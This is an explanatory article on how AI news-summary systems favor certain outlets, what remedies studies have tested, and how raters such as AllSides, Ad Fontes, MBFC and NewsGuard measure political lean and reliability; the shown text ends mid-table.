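The closest newer test covers shopping, hotels and research papers. Song and colleagues had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web and choose among the results. All of them favored some websites over others when the items met the same requirements, and often even when the favored site's item was worse. When a model chose only one of two items, the item that met one fewer requirement typically won 68% of the time if it came from a favored site and the other came from a disfavored one, but 2%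 of the time if the sites were reversed. Newer Llama and Qwen models had stronger preferences than older ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

Current models also respond strongly when a user's saved preferences name an outlet. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) added a note to an AI agent's memory that the user preferred a particular publisher. The chance that this publisher appeared among the first three citations rose by 33 percentage points for left and center publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate for a right-leaning publisher rose from 24% to 78%. This test measures how well a model follows a user's preference, not which outlets it favors by default. Still, two readers who ask the same question about the wage bill could get different selections because one has a saved preference for a newspaper.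 In the 2025 audit by Minici and colleagues, describing the reader as left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference, so naming an outlet may have a much stronger effect than describing the reader's politics.

Models don't respond to every kind of label. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to judge the logic of news comments labeled as written by a human or an AI. People were more forgiving of bad reasoning when the label said a human wrote it, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label. A human or AI label carries less information than an outlet's name, so this result doesn't show that the same models would ignore outlets.

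### Telling a model to ignore the outlet

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction, but in both main studies this helped little or made things worse. Dai and colleagues first told models to keep their answers and citations "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", then tried asking them to analyze the possible political bias of each article before answering. Both instructions increased the tilt to the left in nearly all cases. The second may have backfired because it drew attention to the outlets' politics, though the study didn't test this.

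In a more specific instruction, Khan and colleagues told models to ignore their preconceptions about news outlets and consider only the article's quality, including its evidence. This had little effect on the models' choices and sometimes increased their preference for left and center articles.

Instructions to ignore the outlet worked better in other studies. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) asked models that can read both images and text how credible an article was. Telling them to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore its publisher removed 89% of the gap caused by the outlet. Khan and colleagues used a similar instruction, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the different results. The models and the task differed too. Ignoring the publisher may be easier when rating one article than when choosing among several.

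Park and Kim used GPT-4.1 to rewrite their prompt repeatedly until outlet names had less effect on the labels. The final version was about five times as long as the original and told the model to examine the article's language sentence by sentence. They measured progress with a score that combines how far the labels move when a name appears (S) and how often they move toward the outlet's lean (C).

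Score = √((S² + C²) / 2)

Qwen2.5-72B's labels still moved almost as much when an outlet's name appeared, with S falling only from 0.44 to 0.39, but they no longer moved toward the outlet's lean. Its combined score therefore fell from 0.53 to 0.28, close to the score of about 0.24 that a model ignoring names completely would get. GPT-4.1 improved more clearly, with S falling from 0.27 to 0.09, but a developer who looked only at the combined score would have judged Qwen2.5-72B the greater success.

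Song and colleagues found that supplying missing facts can work better than general instructions. Many of their product pages listed no price, and models sometimes assumed that a favored shop was cheap. Telling the models that the shop's web address had no relation to the price changed almost nothing. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference for the favored shop in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The equivalent for news would be telling the model what it might otherwise guess from the outlet's name, such as whether the reporter read the budget office's study or only a press release about it.

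Telling models that the disfavored shop was usually cheap also reduced the preference. The equivalent for news would be telling the model that the outlets it tends to avoid have high standards. That could easily be false for a particular outlet, and it would replace one prejudice with another. Training on balanced examples worked better, bringing the preference for Amazon over three competitors close to zero, but a company that builds a news product on someone else's model usually can't retrain it.

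### Hiding names until the articles are chosen

A developer can instead remove the outlets' names before the model chooses. This requires no retraining, and it reduced the tilt in all five models in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. It should also help little-known outlets, since Chen and Koudas found that well-known brands gained when a model saw their names on otherwise identical content. A small local newspaper whose reporter read the whole budget study on the wage bill would then have a better chance against a national outlet that summarized the study in a paragraph.

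Removing the name from the top of the article isn't enough to hide the outlet from a model. In tests by Song and colleagues, most of the effect came back when models could see the web address, even with the site's name masked everywhere else. Articles also mention their own publishers in phrases such as "told Fox News", and a model may recognize a famous columnist's style. The names of the people quoted should stay, because a reader needs to know, for example, that an argument against the bill comes from the senator who leads the opposition.

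Dai and colleagues argue against hiding names, because a name helps to distinguish reputable journalism from unverified material. Suppose one article says the wage bill would eliminate 15,000 jobs and another says 150,000, and each attributes its number to state analysts. If the second comes from a lobby group's website, the name could give the model a reason to doubt the article, but the text might not. If five similar articles come from one network of sites, hiding names also conceals that connection, so the model may take repetition for independent confirmation.

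The size of this loss is uncertain. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small experiment in which having a model first rate the trustworthiness of each retrieved document raised its score on a test of truthful answers only from 85.03 to 85.19. Such ratings may help more with news, particularly in the first hours of a story. But an outlet's name protects readers only if the model has information about the outlet, which is unlikely for a site that a campaign set up last month.

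A system can keep most of the benefit of knowing an article's outlet by vetting outlets and choosing articles in separate steps. Before the model sees any articles, another program checks each outlet's ownership and record of accuracy, removes those that fail, and groups articles that share an owner or repeat the same report. The model then chooses among the remaining articles without seeing their publishers. If the model needs to settle a factual conflict, the program can tell it that one outlet has a record of correcting its errors and another doesn't, without naming either. Someone still has to decide which outlets fail the check, and a political bias in that decision would affect every summary. But outsiders can inspect and challenge written criteria, unlike a preference inside a model.

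Developers can test whether the names still matter by running the same articles through the system several times, with the real names, with no names and with the names swapped. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly used text with no named source as its baseline, and found that four models agreed less with the same text when it was attributed to a person from China. If the selection changes with the names, information about the publisher is still affecting it. If the selection stays the same but still favors one side, the cause is in the text or in the set of articles the search returned, and hiding names can't fix either.

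## How outlets are rated for political bias

Studies of how AI systems choose news usually take their left, center and right labels from outside raters such as AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Raters differ in what material they look at, who judges it and how they turn those judgments into numbers.

### Panels and blind surveys

AllSides asks people who disagree politically to judge the same outlet, then averages their answers. According to AllSides' *Editorial Philosophy*, an editorial review uses six to nine panelists, with equal numbers from the left, center and right. A quiz determines each panelist's lean. Each panelist first studies the outlet's homepage, politics section and recent articles alone. The panelists then discuss what they noticed, and some may change their minds. Each then gives the outlet a number from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right). AllSides averages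 the numbers within each political group and then averages the three results. The panel can override the outcome only if every member agrees on another number.

AllSides rates an outlet Left at −3 or below, Lean Left from −2.99 to −1, and Center from −0.99 to +0.99, with matching ranges on the right. It gives Reuters −0.8, so a leftward shift of 0.2 would move Reuters from Center to Lean Left. A system that stores only the label would treat that small shift as a change of category.

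AllSides also runs blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans rate headlines and articles without knowing which outlet published them. Averaging by political group matters more here because the groups may differ in size. Suppose 300 people on the left rate an outlet 0 on average, 100 in the center rate it −1, and 100 on the right rate it −3. The average across all 500 people is −0.8, which is Center, but the average of the three group ratings is −1.33, which is Lean Left. The real surveys use five groups. AllSides says it makes this correction because people on the left may see an outlet that shares their views as being in the middle.

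AllSides usually combines the available reviews and surveys into a final rating, giving less weight to older ones. A review counts fully for seven months, at 55% after 15 months and at 10% after 24 months. If a new review puts an outlet at −0.8 and a 15-month-old survey put it at −2, an ordinary weighted average gives −1.23, or Lean Left. If AllSides recalculated nine months later, the survey would count at only 10% and the outlet would move to Center, even though nobody had read any new articles. AllSides can adjust these results, and it publishes its level of confidence in each rating. Some initial ratings come from a single reviewer.

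AllSides (2026) describes a newer method without discussion, in which six reviewers independently rate 15 headlines and seven full articles, drawn at random from material on the outlet's homepage over several days. Articles count for more than headlines. The method's first use moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left, with a score of −3.57. Reviewers can't pick the most slanted articles, because the selection is random, or sway one another, because they work alone. But seven articles are a small sample of an outlet that covers many subjects.

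Ad Fontes Media, which publishes the Media Bias Chart, rates individual articles and uses those ratings to calculate an outlet's score. Its founder, the former patent lawyer Vanessa Otero, made the first chart as a hobby in 2016. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues) describes the current procedure, updated in July 2026. Staff choose at least 15 articles from a news website over several weeks, favoring those the site displays most prominently. Three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, read each article during a video call and score it separately. They rate bias from −42 to +42 and reliability from 0 to 64.

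Ad Fontes averages the three analysts' scores if they are within eight points of one another on both scales. For example, bias scores of −10, −6 and −4 are close enough, and their average is −6.7. Scores of −14, −6 and −4 are too far apart, so the analysts explain their reasoning and may revise their numbers. If the scores are still too far apart, a second panel rates the article.

Ad Fontes analysts judge bias by three things: the political positions an article advocates, the language it uses for issues and opponents, and what it leaves out. Ad Fontes defines its categories by the positions of current U.S. elected officials. For example, the border between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" on each side is where the typical leaders of that party stand. The rating of an article that supports a $20 minimum wage could therefore move toward the center if Democratic leaders moved further left.

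Ad Fontes scores an outlet by averaging its articles' scores, giving more weight to articles far from zero by a formula it keeps secret. According to Otero and colleagues, *The New York Times* leans left on the chart and *The Wall Street Journal* leans right largely because of their opinion sections. A system that uses only news reports from these papers would rely on ratings that depend heavily on articles it never cites. AllSides reduces this problem by often rating an outlet's opinion pages separately when they differ significantly from its news.

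A score near zero can also mean that an article reports facts with little slant, argues for a centrist position, gives space to strong arguments from both sides, or has nothing to do with politics. For a summary of the wage bill, an article with strong arguments from both sides may be much more useful than one with no arguments, but both can have a bias score near zero.

Ad Fontes Media also uses machine learning to score about 150,000 new articles a day. Its *Methodology* says that the public chart uses only human ratings, while business customers can buy the machine-assisted ones. The machine's scores differ from the human ratings by about four points on average. That difference is small on an 84-point scale, but an article that analysts rate at −3 could easily get a machine score of +1. Article scores still suit a summary system better than outlet scores, because they can identify a conservative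 column in a left-leaning newspaper.

### A rubric with fixed weights

MBFC scores an outlet in four categories and adds the results with fixed weights. MBFC's *Methodology* requires a reviewer to read at least ten headlines and five full stories. Each category gets a score from −10 on the left to +10 on the right:

Bias = 0.35 × economics + 0.35 × social values + 0.15 × news balance + 0.15 × editorial bias

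MBFC works through this example:

| Category | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic system the outlet promotes | −2.5 | 35% | −0.88 |
| Social values it promotes | −7.5 | 35% | −2.63 |
| Balance of its news reporting | −5 | 15% | −0.75 |
| Bias in opinion pieces and loaded language | 0 | 15% | 0.00 |
| Total | | | −4.26 |

The exact total is −4.25, and the difference comes from rounding. This outlet is labeled "Left-Center", which covers scores from −4.9 to −2.0. "Least Biased" runs from −1.9 to +1.9, "Left" starts at −5.0, and "Extreme Left" at −8.0. The scale is the same on the right.

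The weights emphasize what an outlet supports. The outlet in the example would still score −3.5 and be labeled Left-Center if its news reporting were perfectly balanced. An outlet with the worst possible score for left-wing bias in news reporting, but 0 in the other categories, would score −1.5 and be labeled Least Biased. Few real outlets would have that combination of scores, but it shows that the label can be a poor measure of balance in news reports, which are what a summary system mostly reads.

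AllSides rejects rubrics of this kind. Its example is a story with a neutral photo, scored 0 for bias, and a sensational headline, scored 8. The average is 4, but most readers would say the headline outweighs the photo. A panel can take that into account in a way that a formula with fixed weights can't. But a formula lets outsiders see which category produced a label and recalculate the label with other weights. The category scores still depend on human judgment, and one editor at MBFC has the final say over all of them.

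### Who shares an outlet's links

Lean can also be measured without reading the articles. In *DomainDemo*, Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the dataset of Twitter users and voter records behind Yang's audit of AI citations. They matched an account to a voter only if the name was unique within the given city or state in both the Twitter data and the voter records. They then sorted the users into Democrats, independents and Republicans using a data company's estimate of how likely each person was to vote Democratic. Among voters registered with one of the two main parties, the estimate agreed with their registration 94% of the time.

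The researchers collected the links these users posted or retweeted between May 2011 and April 2022. They then calculated each website's score, leaving out the independents:

P = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the share of Republican users who posted a link to the site at least once, and d is the same share among Democrats. If 6% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats shared an outlet, P would be −3/15, or −0.2. CNN's score is −0.132, so Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to share it.

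Under this formula, the limit of −0.33 in Yang's audit meant that an outlet counted as left-leaning only if Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to share it. An outlet could therefore have a clearly Democratic audience and still be in the center.

This method covers more than 129,000 websites, too many for any panel to read. It also avoids arguments about whether reviewers are fair. But it measures an outlet's audience, and a person who shares an article to criticize it counts the same as one who agrees with it. Yang and colleagues also warn that a score of zero means members of both parties were equally likely to share the outlet, not necessarily that the outlet is neutral.

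### Comparing outlets with members of Congress

Economists have measured the lean of news text by comparing it with the speech of politicians whose positions are known. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) counted how often news outlets cited think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member already had a score from the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action, based on votes in Congress and adjusted to make different years comparable. Higher scores are more liberal.

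Suppose there were only two think tanks, one liberal and one conservative, and a newspaper cited the liberal one twice as often. The newspaper would get the same score as a member of Congress who cited them in that two-to-one ratio. Nobody has to judge how liberal each think tank is, because that is estimated from the scores of the members who cite it. Members citing the Heritage Foundation had an average score of 20.0, compared with 53.3 for those citing the Brookings Institution and 80.3 for those citing the Economic Policy Institute.

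Groseclose and Milyo left out editorials and citations that criticized a think tank or gave it a political label. Research assistants who supported Al Gore collected about half of the data, and supporters of George W. Bush collected the other half. They placed every outlet they examined to the left of the average member of Congress, except *The Washington Times* and *Special Report* on Fox News. The average *New York Times* article resembled a speech by Joe Lieberman, a moderate Democrat.

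A few heavily cited groups can affect such results. The American Civil Liberties Union was rated almost exactly in the center, partly because the Republican senator Mitch McConnell often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill. The economics site VoxEU reports that John Gasper found the liberal bias nearly disappears if the analysis leaves out one group, the National Taxpayers Union. Members of Congress cited that group 566 times and the media only 63 times. The study's ranking of outlets may still be useful, but its conclusion about where the center lies is much less secure.

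Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared language instead of citations. According to NBER's summary, *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?*, they used the 2005 record of congressional speeches to find 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans favored "death tax", while Democrats favored "tax cut for the wealthiest". A newspaper's score was more Republican if it used the Republicans' phrases more often.

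The study aimed to explain why newspapers differ in slant. Readers' political preferences explained about 20% of the variation, and NBER describes readers as more important than owners. The phrase method can also rate a single article or an AI summary, because it needs only text. But a short text will contain few of the phrases, and the list has to be kept up to date. Counting phrases also doesn't distinguish a reporter who chose the words "death tax" from one who quoted a senator using them.

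### Reliability ratings

NewsGuard rates outlets' reliability, not their political lean, so its scores won't help a system find the opponents of a wage bill. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that NewsGuard scores a site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 marks a site as unreliable.

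Other raters do not fully separate reliability from political lean. MBFC's score for factual reporting gives 40% of the weight to failed fact checks, 25% each to sourcing and transparency, and 10% to one-sidedness. MBFC also publishes an overall credibility rating, in which an outlet gets three points for being Least Biased but one for being Left or Right. Two equally accurate outlets can therefore differ by two points on a ten-point scale because of their politics. A developer who uses this rating to remove untrustworthy outlets will also remove some that are merely partisan, and those may be the ones that make a side's best case.

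Experts broadly agree about which outlets are more reliable. Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including those from NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes, in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023). The rank correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 means that two sets put outlets in the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated and −1 that one order is the reverse of the other.

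Raters can agree on how outlets rank and still differ on which ones fall below a cutoff. On a common scale from 0 to 1, Fox News got 0.57 from NewsGuard, 0.58 from MBFC and 0.61 from Ad Fontes. A system that applied NewsGuard's threshold of 0.60 to all three scores would exclude Fox News if it used NewsGuard or MBFC and keep it if it used Ad Fontes. Excluding it could remove the most prominent outlet on one side of a disputed political story.

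### Ratings made by language models

A developer could also ask a language model to rate outlets, which is cheap and covers sites that no panel has reviewed. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) gave GPT-4 only an outlet's web address and compared its answers with MBFC's labels. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* used a series of prompts based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combined the answers. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, also let models retrieve outside information and consult other models before giving a rating.

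In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) tested three open models on 27 American and 20 German outlets. They asked about political lean and credibility in separate prompts, in English and German, with two wordings, and repeated each prompt ten times. Consistency depended most on the model. Mixtral gave its most common answer 98% of the time, Llama 3.3 95% and GPT-oss 87%. The language and wording of the prompt had little effect on consistency or accuracy.

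The researchers then compared the models' average ratings with MBFC's and with surveys of American voters. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three models for the American outlets.

| Models' ratings of | Match with MBFC | Match with Democrats | Match with independents | Match with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political lean | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
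| Credibility | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |

The models' ratings of lean roughly matched the views of all three groups, but their ratings of credibility were almost unrelated to Republicans' trust in outlets. MBFC's lean ratings also correlated with the views of both Democrats (0.86) and Republicans (0.75), while its credibility ratings correlated positively with Democrats' trust (0.72) and negatively with Republicans' (−0.47). Americans apparently agree fairly well on which outlets are further left but disagree sharply about which to believe. A system that labels outlets by lean will therefore be easier to defend to both sides than one that excludes outlets for low credibility.

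For German outlets, the models' lean ratings had even higher rank correlations with MBFC's, at 0.93 to 0.97, and correlations of 0.89 or higher with the ratings of all seven groups of German respondents. A high rank correlation requires only that the outlets be in a similar order, so the models could still misjudge where German outlets stand in German politics. MBFC designed its scale mainly for the United States, and an outlet in the middle of the German spectrum could be well to the left on that scale.

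The models may also have remembered MBFC's ratings instead of judging the outlets. GPT-oss mentioned AllSides or MBFC by name in 1.8% of its explanations. If a model saw MBFC's ratings in training, its agreement with them isn't independent evidence that either is right, and the model may do much worse on a site that MBFC hasn't rated.

A larger study, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), found weaker agreement with experts. It was later updated to cover nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, most of them released in 2024. The models rated the credibility of 7,523 websites from their addresses alone. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with a set of combined expert ratings. Averaging several models' answers would therefore do little to correct their mistakes, because they tend to make the same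 ones.

Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with the Animal Legal Defense Fund, because the first group's web address contains the second group's initials. But little-known sites probably don't explain the whole difference from the 2026 study, since Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how accurately the models rated it.

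Yang and Menczer also tested whether the models favored one side. They subtracted the experts' rating of each outlet from the model's, then compared the differences for 2,683 left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets significantly more favorably than the experts' ratings would predict. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem left-leaning because they agree with experts, whose credibility ratings are closer to the views of the left. That can't fully explain this result, because the comparison already accounts for the experts' ratings.

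Telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings in favor of that party's outlets in almost every case. Telling it to answer as an independent reduced the bias and brought its ratings closer to the experts'. Averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about equally well. A developer who uses a model to rate outlets should therefore at least avoid the default prompt, and should keep the reader's politics out of whatever prompt replaces it.

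### Combining ratings and measuring agreement

The news aggregator Ground News groups articles about the same event and shows how many come from outlets on each side. To rate an outlet's lean, it averages ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes and MBFC. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's odd judgment, but it can't remove a bias that all three share. The raters may also influence one another, since AllSides sometimes considers outside ratings when it sets its own.

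An aggregator has to put ratings on one scale before averaging them, and two raters that both call an outlet "Left" can then appear to disagree. To compare their scores with others, Yang and colleagues converted AllSides' "Left" to −1, because it is the leftmost label on that scale, but converted MBFC's "Left" to −0.66, because MBFC has a category further left.

The same comparison is the best available evidence of how closely the methods agree on outlets' political lean. The Twitter-based scores had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with three other sets of scores based on social media data. The correlation was 0.77 with MBFC across 2,986 outlets and 0.74 with AllSides across 189. It was lower with the votes of visitors to AllSides' website (0.61) and with ratings by paid online workers (0.49). The methods agree closely when they use similar evidence. Otherwise, they agree on the general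 order of outlets but not on every outlet.

These correlations probably make the labels look more dependable than they are for outlets near the center. Nearly every method can place a strongly left-wing site to the left of a strongly right-wing one, and such easy cases raise the correlation. A summary system often has to classify outlets like Reuters, where a small difference between raters changes the label. It can handle these cases better by keeping the number and the name of the method, because the methods measure different things:

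| Method | What it examines | Who or what judges | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides editorial review | Homepage, articles and choice of stories | Six to nine reviewers from the left, center and right | Perceived lean of the outlet |
| AllSides blind survey | Headlines and articles without outlet names | Members of the public | Perceived lean of the text |
| Ad Fontes | At least 15 prominent articles per news website | Three analysts per article | Lean relative to current U.S. politicians, with extreme articles counting more |
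| MBFC | At least ten headlines and five stories | Reviewers and one final editor | Mostly the positions the outlet supports |
| DomainDemo | Links shared on Twitter from 2011 to 2022 | A formula | Party balance of the people sharing the outlet |
| Groseclose and Milyo | Think tanks cited in news stories | A statistical model | Similarity to the citations of members of Congress |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Partisan phrases in newspapers | A statistical model | Similarity to the language of each party |
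| Language model | Often only the outlet's name or address | The model | What the model has learned about the outlet, possibly including other ratings |
| NewsGuard | The site's journalistic practices | NewsGuard's staff | Reliability, not lean |

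## What outlet ratings miss

An outlet's left or right rating often doesn't predict which position its article will support, for reasons the raters partly acknowledge. A summary system therefore can't rely on the simplest use of ratings, which is to take one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet.

### One scale for ideology and party

A left-right scale combines ideology (views on matters such as taxes and abortion) with partisanship (support for a party or its leader). In American news the two usually go together, so one number describes most outlets reasonably well. The Bulwark, started in 2018 by conservatives who opposed Donald Trump, is an exception.

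AllSides labeled The Bulwark Lean Right in 2020 on one reviewer's judgment. In December 2025, six reviewers read a sample of its content, and AllSides moved it to Left, with a score of −3.57. AllSides' *The Bulwark* cites some of the content that persuaded them, such as an article comparing immigration policy under Trump to Nazism. Four of the six placed it in Left on average, and the other two in Lean Left.

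Other raters disagree even about which way the outlet leans. Media Bias Fact Check's *The Bulwark* rates the outlet +3.7, or Right-Center, and warns readers not to confuse it with a left-biased source, because it rejects most progressive ideas. Ad Fontes Media's *The Bulwark Bias and Reliability* gives it −4.60 on a scale from −42 to +42, or "Middle". Averaging the ratings would hide this dispute. Dividing each of these scores and AllSides' current −3.91 by the maximum of its scale, then averaging the results, gives −0.13, which would be Center on AllSides' scale.

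Suppose a summarizer uses AllSides' labels to pick one outlet from each side, and a reader asks about an order by Trump to speed up deportations. Before the review moved The Bulwark from right to left, the summarizer could pick *The Guardian* for the left and The Bulwark for the right. Both articles would probably condemn the order, so the summary would include no one who supports it. After the review, even if The Bulwark's articles stayed the same, the summarizer could pick it for the left and Fox News for the right. The summary would then include a defense of the order, but the case against it would come from anti-Trump conservatives, who might say little about what an immigrant-rights group considers most important.

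The new label could cause the same mistake with the minimum-wage bill that the old one caused with deportations. A conservative writer at The Bulwark may well oppose a $20 minimum wage. If the summarizer uses that writer's article to represent the left and a *Wall Street Journal* editorial to represent the right, both will argue against the bill. Left is probably the more useful label for The Bulwark in disputes about Trump, and Lean Right in disputes about economics.

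Before the review, AllSides staff debated whether an anti-Trump outlet belongs on the left at all. AllSides says it doesn't always count anti-Trump content as left-wing, but its panelists felt The Bulwark's criticism came from the left. It also describes types of ideological bias that the left-right scale leaves out, and uses them to explain similar cases. AllSides (2025) reports that 543 people in a blind survey rated *The Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages Lean Left on average, while a panel rated them Lean Right. AllSides kept the Lean Right rating, explaining that people further to the right may see establishment conservatism as centrist or even slightly left-wing.

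The panel described the *Journal*'s opinion pages as pro-free market and anti-populist, among other things. On the wage bill, "pro-free market" is a much better guide than "Lean Right" to what an editorial will argue, but a system that stores only the five-category label doesn't keep that description.

### Averages that hide differences within an outlet

An outlet's score can be near zero because its content has little slant or because strong slants in opposite directions cancel out. For example, critics asked why Ad Fontes Media's chart placed the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* closer to the center than *The Wall Street Journal*. Ad Fontes founder Vanessa Otero replied in Poynter (2023) that analysts had found podcast episodes with a strong or hyper-partisan slant on both the left and the right, which averaged out near the center. Most of the *Journal*'s articles had little bias, but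 several were strongly right-wing and moved its average to the right.

Otero defends this by saying that Ad Fontes calls this part of its chart "middle or balanced bias" instead of "unbiased", and that it rates every item separately. Both are true, and a user can see the spread by looking up the individual ratings. But a summarizer that receives only the average might choose the podcast as a moderate voice on the wage bill and get an episode from either extreme.

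The Bulwark's articles also vary widely. The 25 that Ad Fontes lists have scores from −13.67 to +11.33, with sixteen left of zero, eight right of it and one exactly zero. The scores' standard deviation is about 7 points, more than the distance between the outlet's overall score and zero. An article picked at random therefore has a good chance of leaning the opposite way from the outlet.

*Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) provides the best evidence that straight news differs less between outlets than their reputations suggest. The researchers started with 803,146 articles that 15 American outlets published in 2013, used software to find the political ones, and had 749 online workers judge a sample of 10,502. Each worker said whether an article was positive, neutral or negative toward Democrats and, separately, toward Republicans. The researchers converted the two answers to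 numbers and averaged them, giving a score from −1 (favorable to Democrats) to +1 (favorable to Republicans).

*The New York Times* scored −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. An article that is neutral toward Democrats and "somewhat positive" toward Republicans would score 0.25, so the 0.16 gap between the two outlets is smaller than a one-step change in the answer to one question. About 70% of the news articles in the *Times* were neutral, 20% favored Democrats and 10% favored Republicans. The outlets also covered similar subjects, except for scandals. Scandals involving Democrats made up almost 10% of political articles at Fox News and 4% at the *Times*, while scandals involving Republicans made up 1.5% at Fox News and 4% at the *Times*.

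These results predate Trump's presidency, and outlets may have diverged since. The questions were also only about parties. A report that quotes three economists in favor of a higher minimum wage and none against could still be neutral toward both parties. And a worker who reads one article can't know what the reporter left out. The study therefore shows that most news reports don't openly favor a party, but not that they treat every dispute fairly.

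Even so, the finding is a problem for a summarizer that takes one article from each side. If it picks news reports on the wage bill from the *Times* and Fox News, it may get two similar accounts of the vote and no developed argument from either side. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) provides similar evidence. It uses a collection of articles from Fox News, *The New York Times* and HuffPost. Human annotators had judged the leaning of each article, and they rated many from each outlet as centrist.

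The same article can also get different ratings depending on which outlet publishes it. AllSides moved the Associated Press (AP) from Lean Left to Left, but many newspapers with other ratings reprint AP reports. If a summarizer uses an AP story from AP's website to represent the left and the same story from a conservative local newspaper to represent the right, it is using one source for both sides.

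Audience-based scores have a related weakness. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), a study of German news on Twitter, points out that people on different sides may share different articles from the same outlet. An outlet with a middle score may therefore publish articles that appeal to every side, or different articles that each appeal to one side.

### News and opinion under one name

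The largest predictable difference within an outlet is between its news and opinion pages. A single score for Fox News, for example, describes neither well. Budak and colleagues found that its news reports averaged 0.03, close to neutral, but its opinion pieces averaged 0.28. Of those opinion pieces, 63% favored Republicans and 6% favored Democrats.

Raters have partly fixed this by rating some parts of an outlet separately. Poynter (2021) reports that AllSides rated the opinion section of *The New York Times* Left and its news section Lean Left. AllSides also rates RealClearPolitics Center for its collection of links to other outlets and Lean Right for its own articles. Separate ratings help a summarizer only if it can tell which one applies. If it matches ratings by domain name, every article on a site gets the same label. It can avoid this by first classifying the article as news or opinion,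 which language models can do from the text.

Separate ratings for news and opinion are still a poor guide to guest columns, which editors often choose because the writers disagree with the newspaper. The Republican senator's column against the wage bill would appear in a left-leaning newspaper's opinion section, which would be rated even further left than its news section. A system that used the more precise opinion rating would therefore misjudge the column more than one that used the news rating.

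### The center as a mark of quality

A center rating doesn't mean that an outlet is more neutral or trustworthy, though users of bias ratings often assume it does. AllSides tells readers that "Center doesn't mean better!" and that it doesn't rate accuracy. According to Poynter, Julie Mastrine of AllSides sees this misconception among people who come across its chart. She said center outlets may omit stories that matter to people and may be inaccurate. Otero makes the same point about Ad Fontes, whose chart shows reliability on a separate axis.

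MBFC, in contrast, gives an outlet fewer points toward its credibility rating the further it is from the center. The rating also depends on factual reporting, traffic and age. An outlet with six or more points is normally rated high credibility, and one with three to five is rated medium.

MBFC's points for The Bulwark show how this works:

| | Current rating (Right-Center) | If MBFC moved it to Left | If MBFC moved it to Least Biased |
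|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reporting: High | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Traffic: Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Credibility | High | Medium | High |

If MBFC moved The Bulwark to the left, where AllSides places it, the outlet would lose its high credibility rating even if it had published no new errors. A summarizer that accepts only highly credible outlets would then drop it.

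There is some reason to trust a one-sided outlet less, because it may leave out facts that hurt its side. But MBFC already lowers an outlet's factual reporting score for such omissions, so its combined credibility rating counts one-sidedness twice. MBFC says its ratings are structured human judgments and doesn't claim they are perfectly objective. A developer can avoid the double counting by using only the factual reporting score.

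News agencies and other center outlets mostly report what happened and quote each side briefly. For the wage bill, they would supply the date of the vote and the budget office's figures. The best arguments for and against the bill are more likely to appear in outlets that favor one side, so a summary based only on center outlets can miss them.

### American scales and small samples

The main raters set their scales by American politics. MBFC says its current method reduces this problem but remains "primarily tailored to the political landscape of the United States", and asks readers to keep that in mind when they look at other countries. AllSides' *What does a “Lean Left” media bias rating mean?* lists support for government services, including healthcare, among the possible signs of a Lean Left outlet. In Britain, the Conservative Party also supports the tax-funded National Health Service,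 so an American rater could see a British newspaper as left-wing for defending a service that both main parties support.

AllSides moved the British newspaper *The Guardian* from Lean Left to Left based on surveys of Americans and a panel review. Few people in Britain would deny that the paper is on the left, and American ratings may put foreign outlets in roughly the right order, as they seem to in Germany. But the cutoffs between categories are less likely to apply in other countries. If American cutoffs put most of a country's newspapers in Left or Center, a summarizer looking for a right-wing outlet may find only a fringe site and present it as the voice of that country's conservatives.

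Small samples are a problem in every country. The AllSides reviewers who moved The Bulwark to Left read only seven full articles. AllSides publishes its confidence level, which was "medium" for The Bulwark in June 2026. MBFC's minimum is five articles, though it says its reviewers may read much more. Ad Fontes panels once read as few as three articles from an outlet, according to Poynter, but the current minimum for a news website is 15.

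Two surveys of The Bulwark show how much a rating can depend on the sample:

| Review by AllSides | Raters | Result | Overall score afterwards |
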